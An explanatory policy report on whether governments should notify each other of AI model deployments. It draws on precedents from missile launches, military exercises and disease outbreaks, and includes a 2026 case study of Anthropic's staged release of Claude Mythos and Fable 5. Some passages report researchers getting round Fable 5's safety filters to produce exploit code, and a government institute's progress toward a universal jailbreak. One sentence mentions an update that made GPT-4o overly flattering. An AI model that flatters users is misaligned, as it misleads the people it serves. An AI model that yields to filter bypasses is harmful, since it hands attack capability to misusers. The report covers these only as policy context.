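# Which AI deployments states should tell each other about: model releases, open weights, internal use and updates

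## What it means to notify another state of an AI deployment

Notification between states means one government telling another about something that it, or someone under its jurisdiction, is about to do or has just done. States have long notified each other of missile launches and large military exercises so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Governments could also misread the deployment of advanced AI. If a company deploys a new model that finds flaws in other countries' software, a rival government may hear of it late and misjudge what it means. Whether governments should notify each other of such deployments, and of which ones, is an open question. The question mainly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

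### Notice, permission, incident reports and verification

Diplomats would class such a notice as a confidence-building measure, a step to reduce mistrust and misunderstanding between states without limiting what each may do. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says the term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, notify each other of them and let others observe. These practices were voluntary, but Puscas notes that states that abruptly dropped long-standing voluntary practices met stern political reactions, so a government that starts giving notice takes on a kind of obligation.

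Such measures are more modest than arms control. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues that neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would restrain innovation or shift the balance of AI power, and that neither comes with enforcement or verification. The same would hold for notice of deployments, which would give the recipient no veto.

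Licensing differs from notification because the deployment must wait for approval. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes a de facto licensing system in the United States, where the authorities use export controls to decide which models are available to the public, to approved users only, or to nobody. China has its own pre-deployment review. Both systems are domestic, but they help explain why a government might be wary of even a duty to inform another state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path in which companies first notify their government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval. A state that fears notification between governments could also turn into a need for approval will want the agreement to rule out a veto explicitly.

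Notice also differs from an incident report, which someone files because something has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting runs one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets set criteria. Notice of a deployment fits neither description well. Like an incident report, it needs a trigger, meaning a test that decides whether an event must be notified, but the event is a plan, and nothing need have failed. The Forum warns that if the trigger for incident reports is defined too broadly, important reports get lost among unimportant ones, and the same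 applies to notice.

Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, prefer the word "notification" even for incidents, because "reporting" sounds like regulation. Using the same word for incidents and deployments can mislead, because their proposal covers sudden events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response, not a company's planned launch of a working model.

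Verifying a notice is a further step, and the recipient may have no means of doing it. In 2023 a workshop of AI companies, academics, officials and civil society groups discussed this problem for system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses, limits and test results. In the workshop's proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out that outsiders often cannot reproduce what a card contains, and that adversaries may have reasons to overstate or understate what their models can do. States can also make honest mistakes. Puscas describes how states that file yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention sometimes submit wrong information because they ran short of time or their agencies failed to coordinate, and how such errors can damage the trust that the declarations should build.

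### Governments that report on companies

A general staff knows when a military exercise will start because it gives the order, but a government announcing an AI deployment would usually be passing on the plans of a private company, which can change the date the night before. Shoker and colleagues report that some participants worried policymakers may struggle to give assurances abroad if they do not know what capabilities exist within their own borders.

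Governments have begun to close that gap. On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Carvao (2026) reported in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. In China, the Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments of models before deployment, according to Karson and Koh. Both arrangements mainly cover models intended for release to users, so a government that relies on them may know far less about a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

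A state that knows about a deployment also needs someone responsible for telling other states. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the American bodies involved in frontier AI, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury. No single one is clearly in charge of model evaluation, release decisions or the diplomacy of risk reduction, and China has a similar problem. Until each side decides who speaks for it, a notice could get lost, or two agencies could send conflicting ones. Karson and Koh see a similar danger in messages about incidents, where a state's poor visibility at home could cause misperception abroad. They would start building a channel anyway, because domestic reporting may take too long to mature.

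### What the 2023 workshop and the UNIDIR survey proposed

Two efforts to list confidence-building measures for AI might be expected to include advance notice of deployments. Neither does.

OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted the 2023 workshop. Its participants settled on six measures:

- crisis hotlines between states
- sharing of incidents, possibly through a common database
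- system cards and similar transparency documents
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-made content to its source
- joint exercises, both adversarial testing of models and simulated crises
- sharing of datasets and evaluations, for example to teach models which weapons-related requests to refuse

System cards come closest to a notice, but developers typically publish them to everyone when a model comes out, which gives foreign governments no time to prepare. In discussing incidents, Shoker and colleagues leave open what should count as one and suggest that the word might cover a new and dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a biochemical agent, as well as large-scale misuse. A state that reported such a capability before launch would in effect be giving notice. The organizers left cyber risks to other forums, which may partly explain the omission of advance notice, since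 time to repair vulnerable software is among the better arguments for it.

In late May 2024, UNIDIR brought together delegates from all the UN's regional groups to score ten suggested measures, some with two variants. They scored each from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for expected impact. Some of the average scores follow.

| Suggested measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
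| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish best practices for testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on areas of high or unacceptable risk | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI-enabled weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Create a new international mechanism for exchanges on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
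| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The study mentions notification only as a precedent from other fields, where it covers spacecraft launches, risky maneuvers in orbit and large military maneuvers. None of the ten items on the study's list involves one state telling another that a model is about to go into use. The closest idea came up in discussion, where someone suggested incident reporting or a way to signal unexpected system behavior.

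Nobody asked states to score advance notice in 2024, so they did not reject it, and the survey allows only a guess at how they would have answered. Delegates found funding training in legal reviews of weapons slightly more acceptable (3.3) than publishing how their own reviews work (3.0). Puscas suggests that states may be less inclined to share information about their own processes, which would count against notice, but publishing best practices for testing scored well. The differences are small, and Puscas presents the results as illustrative of the states that took part, not of the whole UN membership.

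### From training to use

Because these lists omit deployments, they also do not define a notifiable event, meaning one that a state has undertaken to report to another. The history of a hypothetical model shows which events might count.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January. It now has the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. The company does not yet know everything the model can do. Shoker and colleagues note that new capabilities are often discovered only in later testing.

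In February the company's engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments. This is internal deployment, which means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders also have access. Testing alone would not count, though the two are hard to tell apart when the same engineers test the model by giving it real tasks.

In April the company opens the model to a few dozen partners, perhaps banks and operating system makers. Partner access is one step in a staged release, in which a company opens a model to wider and wider groups.

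The public launch follows in June. Anyone who signs up can then use the model through an app or connect their own software to it. The company keeps the weights on its servers, so it can still watch for abuse, refuse requests and withdraw the product.

In September the company may publish the weights for anyone to download. After such an open-weight release, strangers can retrain the model. The 2023 workshop proceedings mention an early case in which someone retrained GPT-J, an openly available model, on posts from the forum 4chan. The hosting site Hugging Face first restricted and then removed the retrained model, but this did not affect the copies of the original on other people's machines.

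The company may update the model at any point by retraining it, connecting it to new tools, letting it work longer without supervision, or loosening its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and access rules that limit what users can get it to do. An unannounced change is called a silent update, and the product's name may stay the same. A notice regime has to define a major change, meaning an update large enough to require a new notice. The definition has to account for safety as well as capability, because either can change without the other. Shoker and colleagues stress that a model's performance can improve with little change in its safety. A company can also weaken a filter and leave the model as capable as before.

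Companies do not always follow this order. Some publish weights on launch day, some never do, and many models are released without a partner stage.

### What notice could achieve, and at what cost

The most obvious benefit of notification is that launches surprise other governments less. A government that knows of a launch two weeks ahead can brief its ministers and have experts ready to study the model on the first day.

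A warning may also give defenders time to repair software. If a model is good at finding unknown flaws, attackers and defenders will both want to use it, and hospitals or power companies cannot install fixes overnight. But a date alone does not tell defenders what to fix, so notice would probably do more good if it came with early access for them or a list of the flaws already found. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that defenders in allied states need the same capabilities that lead producer states to restrict a model, such as autonomous discovery of vulnerabilities, and recommends schemes that preserve those defenders' access. Early access and lists of flaws are much harder to offer to a rival than to an ally.

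Another risk is that states misjudge a rival's progress. MacCarthy describes American suspicion that entities in China could use advanced US models against critical infrastructure, and similar fears among China's leaders. A government that knows little may assume the worst and speed up its own work. Shoker and colleagues judge that accurate information generally favors stability, though workshop participants also warned of information overload and said that too much transparency undermines deterrence in some cases. That judgment draws on the study of military crises, and there is no comparable record for AI models.

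The risks of notifying another state depend largely on what the message contains. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would keep US–China talks on AI safety away from the methods each side uses to make models disclose sensitive data, and from specialist knowledge in fields like biology. It also wants the US government to work closely with developers so that officials do not accidentally reveal trade or security secrets. Even from a date alone, a rival's companies learn when to hurry and its intelligence services learn where to look. If the model is not yet public, the notice may also alert them to weights worth stealing. Failing to send a notice can do harm too, since a rival may mistake an oversight for concealment.

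### Five questions for each event

These gains and costs vary a great deal from one event to another. Five questions help to sort them.

1. Does it have a clear date? A promise of two weeks' notice means nothing unless both sides can say what the two weeks lead up to. A public launch has a day and often an hour. Use inside a company may spread from one team to the next without any moment that anyone would call the start.

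2. Can it be undone? OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it can roll back deployments worldwide, and that it had done so after an update made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. Where a company can reverse a step, a prompt message afterward may be good enough. Where it cannot, only earlier notice leaves time to prepare.

3. Do its effects cross borders? A model that helps staff with payroll is of no concern to another state. One that can break into foreign networks plainly is, even if only a hundred people in one building can use it.

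4. Can others already see it? For a product on open sale, a diplomatic note adds some lead time and perhaps a contact to call. For a hidden deployment it may be the recipient's only source, which also makes it hard to check.

5. What does notice give away? The answer may be a launch date that the press will have by Friday, or it may be the existence of a capability that a rival did not suspect. A government will be least willing to send the second kind of message, though it is the one from which the recipient would learn most.

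## How notice of missile launches, military exercises and disease outbreaks was defined

Governments have already defined when to give notice of missile launches, military exercises and disease outbreaks. The missile agreements cover every launch of a certain kind, the European rules on exercises depend mainly on the number of troops involved, and the rules on outbreaks leave the decision to health officials, who use a set of questions to make it.

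### Missile launches

The United States and the Soviet Union took 17 years to agree on a launch notice rule that left no gaps. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988), a 1971 agreement required notice only of launches that would go beyond the launching state's territory toward the other side. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required each side to warn ships and aircraft away from danger areas, but the warnings did not have to name the danger. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, did not cover submarine launches or single launches within a state's own territory.

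The agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on May 31, 1988, covers any launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). The launching state must give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact at least 24 hours ahead. It sends this notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two sides had agreed to set up the year before.

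The agreement allows for delays and lets states keep some details secret. A notice is valid for four days, counting from the planned launch date, and a state that postpones the launch within those days or cancels it need not send another notice. For a launch from a submarine, the state need only name a sea or one quarter of an ocean, which reveals little about the submarine's position. The launching state also decides how large an impact area to declare, and it does not have to explain the purpose of the test or what the missile can do. Three years later, the START I treaty required each side to disclose more by stating the radio frequencies on which a test missile would broadcast its data.

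The 1988 agreement still operates between the United States and Russia, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) lists similar agreements between Russia and China and between India and Pakistan.

The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct extended the practice to many more states and to the rockets that carry satellites. Its text, reproduced in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Key documents about the HCoC*, calls for notice before launches and test flights of ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles. A notice should include the rocket's generic class, the planned launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The Code sets no minimum lead time, so a state could comply with a message sent an hour before launch. The United States and 40 other states have urged at least 24 hours' notice, according to Kurs' *USA and 40 other states urge advance warning of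 intercontinental missile launches*.

Joining the Code is voluntary, and the Swedish research institute SIPRI notes that the Code has no mechanism for verifying what states declare. Compliance has been uneven. The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* reports that the United States agreed only in 2010 to give notice of most of its launches, partly in the hope that Russia, which had voluntarily sent such notices for years, would reciprocate.

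### Military exercises and the Zapad dispute

A missile launch either happens or does not, but armies train every day, and nobody wants a notice for each platoon on a firing range. States therefore agreed on a size. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 set it at more than 25,000 troops, with 21 days' notice. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), the current version of rules agreed in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, lowered the number and doubled the time. States must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise on land that involves any of the following:

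- 9,000 troops
- 250 battle tanks
- 500 armored combat vehicles
- 250 heavy artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers

The host must also invite observers from the other participating states when an exercise involves at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Troops count toward these totals when they take part in the same exercise under a single operational command.

The rules make an exception for snap exercises, which commanders call without warning their own troops. Six weeks' public notice would warn the troops, so the state has to notify the others only when the exercise begins. BelTA's *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document* (2025) reports one such notice, which Belarus sent during the exercise and described as voluntary.

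Russia and Belarus held their joint exercise Zapad 2017 from September 14 to 20. They announced 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have required them to invite observers. This total, which Belarus gave in its formal notice, comprised 7,200 Belarusian soldiers, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 Russians in Russia, according to Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope*. In a critical account of the exercise, NATO (2017) reported that Russia sent no notice on the grounds that so few troops would exercise on its own soil.

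Other estimates were much larger. In *Formations and Units involved in ‘Zapad-2017’ Russian-Belarussian strategic exercises*, Igor Sutyagin of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, went through open sources and official Russian statements unit by unit. He arrived at about 48,000 troops, fewer than half of them in the areas that Russia and Belarus had declared. The National Interest's *The Other Russian Military Exercises of Fall 2017* gives a total of nearly 150,000 for all the exercises that the two countries officially reported in that period, but many of those exercises had little to do with Zapad.

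| Source of the figure | Troops | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 12,700 | Exercises officially labeled Zapad |
| RUSI | about 23,000 | The officially declared exercise areas |
| RUSI | about 48,000 | Linked activity across Russia and Belarus |
| NATO, citing foreign analysts | 60,000–70,000 | About 12,000 troops in Belarus, the rest in Russia |
| The National Interest | nearly 150,000 | All officially reported exercises, with repetitions |

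Much of the disagreement is about where one exercise ends and the next begins. Dmitry Gorenburg, a researcher at the American institute CNA, thought the official count for Belarus and nearby parts of Russia was probably fairly accurate. "The trick," he said in Business Insider's *Russia just finished the Zapad military exercises that freaked out NATO*, was that Russia had many other official exercises going on nearby. On this reading, Russia could report an accurate number by giving other parts of the same activity a different name. But RUSI's figure for the declared areas alone was 23,000, well above the official 12,700, which suggests some undercounting there too. *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games* (Nordwall, 2017) reported that when NATO's secretary general complained of a discrepancy that October, Russia's ambassador disputed the way NATO countries counted.

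NATO's table of Russia's yearly exercises makes it hard to believe that the announced totals fell just under the limit by coincidence. In the west and south, where the Vienna Document applies, Russia announced 11,900 troops in 2009, 11,920 in 2013 and 12,500 in 2016. NATO estimates that the 2013 exercise involved 90,000 troops and the 2016 one 120,000. In the center and east of the country, which the rules do not cover, Russia announced 100,000 troops in 2014 and 95,000 in 2015. NATO is a party to this dispute and its estimates are open to question, but the announced figures come from Russia itself.

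Russia also often used the exception for snap exercises. Its chief of the general staff said in late 2017 that the country had held 24 large snap exercises since a 2013 presidential decree, and some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops.

Evasion hurt all sides, because other governments guessed at what they had not been reliably told. RUSI's *Zapad-2017* records that Poland estimated about 100,000 troops, Lithuania 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000. Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) says the true number was almost certainly lower than the 100,000 in early Western reports. Because Russia's neighbors did not believe its notice, they expected a larger exercise than the one that took place. Keir Giles, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called Russia's misreporting an established way around the Vienna Document and warned that an obsession with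 troop numbers could hide more important aspects of the exercise.

### Disease outbreaks

Until 2005, international rules required countries to report outbreaks of three diseases. Such a list cannot cover a disease that nobody has seen before, and it did not include SARS, which spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. The revised International Health Regulations cover any event that might become a public health emergency of international concern. As *Global Public Health Security* explains, such a broad duty required a procedure for recognizing these events, and the procedure requires some judgment.

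The procedure is in Annex 2 of the Regulations. The current text appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a circular from the World Health Organization, and for most countries it took effect in September 2025. Officials begin by checking the event against a short list. A single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype or SARS requires notice whatever the circumstances. For anything else that might be of international concern, they answer four questions:

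1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

Two "yes" answers, to any of the four, mean that the country must notify WHO.

If a hospital reports a dozen cases of severe pneumonia, some of them among its own nurses, and the laboratory finds no known cause, the country must notify. The guidance in Annex 2 lists cases among health staff as a sign of serious impact, so the answer to the first question is yes. It lists an unknown agent as an example of an unusual event, so the answer to the second is also yes. Those two answers are enough, even if officials do not yet know whether the illness will spread abroad. A cholera outbreak in a district that has one every rainy season might get only one "yes". Officials would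 not notify yet, but would go through the questions again when they learned more.

The deadlines for reporting a disease outbreak depend on when officials learn of it, because nobody can say which day it began. National authorities must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and a country has 24 hours after its assessment to notify WHO. It must then keep sending details, such as laboratory results and the number of deaths. If officials know too little to answer the assessment questions, they should still consult WHO.

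WHO can take up reports from sources other than a country's government and ask the country to verify them. The country then has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO does not make information about a notified event generally available to other states until certain conditions are met, such as WHO confirming that the disease is spreading internationally. This gives a country that reports early some protection from an immediate reaction by its trading partners.

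### How officials apply the four questions

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the procedure on 175 past events. An investigator answered the four questions for each event, using only information available when it happened. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The investigator would have given notice of 44 of those 46, but also of 80 of the other 129, so only about a third of the notices would have been for events of international concern.

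The investigator's answers matched the experts' verdicts 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but only 58% on whether an event was unusual and 50% on whether it was serious, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no question. Edelstein and colleagues suggest more precise wording for these last two questions and better training, though they accept many false alarms in order to miss few real emergencies. The study used one investigator who applied the criteria strictly, so it measures how well the questions predict what will matter, but gives little evidence of whether officials in different countries would answer alike.

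Each country must keep an office, called a national focal point, reachable at all times for messages to and from WHO. In 2009 researchers invited these offices to judge ten fictional events. Edelstein and colleagues report that agreement was high, and that officials who relied on personal judgment notified less often than those who applied the criteria strictly.

In practice, the procedure's use has been less uniform. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 13% of respondents said they had never notified WHO of a potential emergency. Most of those who had relied mostly or completely on Annex 2, but 4% did not use it at all. Only 5% said they had decided against notifying WHO of a potential emergency. One explained that, as the secondary focal point, they were not responsible, and another cited "maybe fear of its impact". Officials have little incentive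 to admit withholding a notice, so the real share may be higher.

### A count or a judgment

The Vienna Document tends to cover too little, and Annex 2 too much. Under the Vienna Document's threshold of 13,000 troops, a state can hold an exercise many times that size without observers by dividing it on paper into smaller ones. Annex 2's test of two "yes" answers to four questions catches nearly every event that matters, but also many that don't. WHO can handle the false alarms because countries send few notices. A system that received more would have the problem the Frontier Model Forum raised about incident reports, where unimportant reports make the important ones harder to find.

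Outsiders can use a numerical limit to show that a state broke the rule. Sutyagin could list battalions, add them up and compare the total with the published limit. Nobody can show in the same way that a health ministry was wrong to call an outbreak "not serious", at least until it causes deaths elsewhere. But a state that knows the limit also knows exactly how large an exercise it can hold without giving notice. The four questions about an outbreak's effects are harder to plan around, because relabeling an outbreak does not stop it from spreading. However, an official who fears the consequences can still answer "no" and sound sincere.

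Annex 2 reduces this weakness by combining judgment with a few fixed rules, so no official has to decide whether smallpox is serious. WHO also has the right to follow up reports from other sources, which makes it riskier for a government to stay silent, since a doctor or journalist may report the outbreak first. The 1988 missile agreement avoids both problems by having no threshold, which is practical when the events are rare and unmistakable.

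### What carries over to software

The form of a missile notice would suit an AI model quite well. A government could state the type of deployment, a range of dates and a person to call, without describing what the model can do, much as the 1988 agreement lets a submarine's position stay vague. If the notice stayed valid for a set period, like the four days for missiles, the government would not have to send a new one each time a company moved its launch by two days. An office that answers at any hour is as useful for AI deployments as it is for disease outbreaks.

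Any AI agreement that requires long notice would need an exception like the one for snap exercises. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its model has to repair it at once and cannot wait 42 days. Russia's record with snap exercises suggests that the exception should be narrow.

The date is harder to apply to AI because a model may reach its users in stages over several months, whereas a missile launches at a particular minute. The health rules are a better guide here because their deadline runs from when officials have assessed the event. A government could likewise promise notice within a day of learning that a company had started using a powerful model internally. Notice after the fact would give the recipient no time to prepare, so it would not suit the publication of weights.

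A commercial model also has no state in charge of it. Space launches are a partial precedent, since private companies carry out many of them and the Hague Code still covers them. The Code asks for yearly information on launch programs only as far as is "consistent with commercial and economic confidentiality principles". But a government will know when a rocket company plans to launch, because the company needs a launch site and cleared airspace, while a software company can change a model on its own servers without asking anyone. The Health Regulations address a similar gap by requiring states to build reporting from local clinics up to the national level. A notice regime for AI would probably need something similar between companies and their governments.

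Outsiders can also see much of what the military agreements cover. Satellites and radar detect a missile launch whether or not anyone has announced it, so the notice explains something the other side will see. Tanks on a railway line are visible too, which is how analysts could dispute the figures for Zapad. Foreign governments cannot observe a model running inside a company in the same way. There is also no obvious unit to count. The computing power used in training comes closest, but the company holds the records, and it could split one large change into small updates as Russia split its exercises.

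A missile test is over within an hour, after which the notice is no longer needed. An AI model stays in use for months and its developer keeps changing it, so a notice that was accurate at release may soon mislead. Of these arrangements, only the Health Regulations require a state to keep sending information about an event after giving notice of it.

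## Claude Mythos in 2026 and the question of when a model is released

Anthropic, an American AI company, gave access to its model Claude Mythos in stages during 2026. Its staff used the model first, then a few dozen security partners, and then the public. An order from the US government later led the company to take the model offline for nearly three weeks. Two governments that had promised to notify each other "before release" could have disagreed about which of these steps counted as the release.

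Anthropic used the word "release" in two ways in the system card for the first version, Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote in a footnote that "the model has not been released", but elsewhere explained why it had decided to "release the model to a small number of partners".

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Staff begin using Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Staff and about 50 partners |
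| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on frontier models; Anthropic expands its partner program | Staff and partners, with about 150 more partners to join |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable), partners (Mythos) |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreigners from both models | No customers |
| June 26 | The government readmits some US organizations | More than 100 US institutions (Mythos) |
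| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | The public (Fable), selected US organizations (Mythos) |
| September 1 | Version 5.1 | The public (Fable), vetted partners (Mythos) |
| November 9 | Version 5.2 | The public (Fable), approved applicants (Mythos) |

### From staff to security partners

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Before opening it to staff, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it would not damage the company's own systems, which it had not done with any earlier model. Staff began using a first early version on February 24. In testing, Anthropic found that the model could, without human help, discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. The company then decided against a general launch, though its safety policy did not require that.

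In March, before Anthropic had announced anything, Fortune reported that the company was testing a model that posed security risks, and shares in cybersecurity firms fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

On April 7 Anthropic announced the model together with a program that gives early access to people who defend important software. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations without naming them.

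Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in about a month of tests, and 99% of them still needed attention at the time of the announcement, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and repairing flaws was now slower than finding them. On the same day it invited about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries, including some organizations that work in power, water and health care.

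### How the executive order works

Also on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Agencies had 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of what AI models can do in advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
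3. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies.
4. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the two sides choose those partners together.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in this process authorizes a licensing requirement.

The 30 days are counted back from the day partners get access, not from the public launch. If the process had existed in the spring and had covered Mythos Preview, the government could have begun testing on March 8, 30 days before the April announcement and 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. Use by staff alone would not have triggered any deadline. The order makes 30 days the maximum and, unlike the 1988 missile agreement, sets no minimum, so a developer could offer the government a single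 afternoon of testing.

A classified threshold would make a poor trigger for notice between states, though it may work domestically. Without knowing the threshold, foreign analysts could not check American notices against it the way Sutyagin checked Russia's troop numbers. The recipient of a notice would also learn that the NSA rated the model highly for hacking, which Washington might prefer to keep secret.

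The order could still let the American government learn of its companies' plans earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the process as a voluntary notification and review window. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, advise developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. If companies do so, American officials will often know of a launch several weeks ahead. But the Congressional Research Service points out that major developers might decline to take part or that the criteria might cover too few models. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers. If a government passed such details on to other states, attackers would have more places to steal them from.

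### The launch and withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but filters redirected requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They also redirected suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. According to Anthropic, requests were redirected in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 ran without the cyber filters, and only the security partners could use it. Anthropic also planned a third version for biology researchers, with the biology filters off and the cyber filters on.

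There was one notifiable event on June 9 if the rule counts models, and two if it counts products. Counting models makes some sense, because anyone who fully bypasses Fable's filters is in effect using Mythos. But it would leave out who can use the model and with what restrictions, which is much of what another state needs to know.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an order under export-control rules. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so foreign security partners presumably kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

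The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic reported that many less capable models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in redeploying Fable, but it named the models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison.

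The export rules also define "release", and they can treat releasing technology to a foreigner as an export even if nothing crosses a border. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, officials have said that potential access alone is not a release, and a model's future answers do not exist yet. The essay also notes that the government had rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for model weights. Lawyers may therefore disagree about whether Anthropic "released" anything to a foreign user who had an account but had not yet asked a question.

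On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to reopen Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). According to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter called these institutions "trusted partners", the phrase used in the executive order.

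OpenAI had to accept a similar arrangement. It confirmed on the same day that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The company added that this process should not become the long-term default.

The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to conditions including proactive work on security. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1 with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

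### An unpublished framework

The executive order left the details to a framework that agencies were to finish by August 1. In July, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that the government had not published its procedures, standards or definitions. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the government reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to make it public, and considers the framework "voluntary" in name only. The text was still secret on October 13. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

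The events of June explain the doubts about the word "voluntary". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on June 26, argued that the order had really set up an involuntary system of advance approval, and cited the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the approvals to Politico as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

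Under this control, a government decides who may use a model and from when, so it can tell other states the date with some confidence. It could not do so if it only heard of a company's plans. But the secrecy removes much of this benefit, because another state would not know whether a model had been through the process, or whether silence meant that nothing was coming.

### What other governments heard, and from whom

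Britain was told more about Claude Mythos Preview than most countries were. Anthropic briefed the US and UK governments around the time of the April announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Some government organizations had also tested the model for cyber, weapons and other risks, and Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment. The model's system card does not name these organizations or give the dates of their tests.

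The record for Fable 5 is clearer. In the weeks before the June launch, Anthropic worked with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to look for ways around the safeguards. In what Anthropic called a brief testing window, the institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. British officials therefore knew about the product, and something about its weaknesses, before it went on sale.

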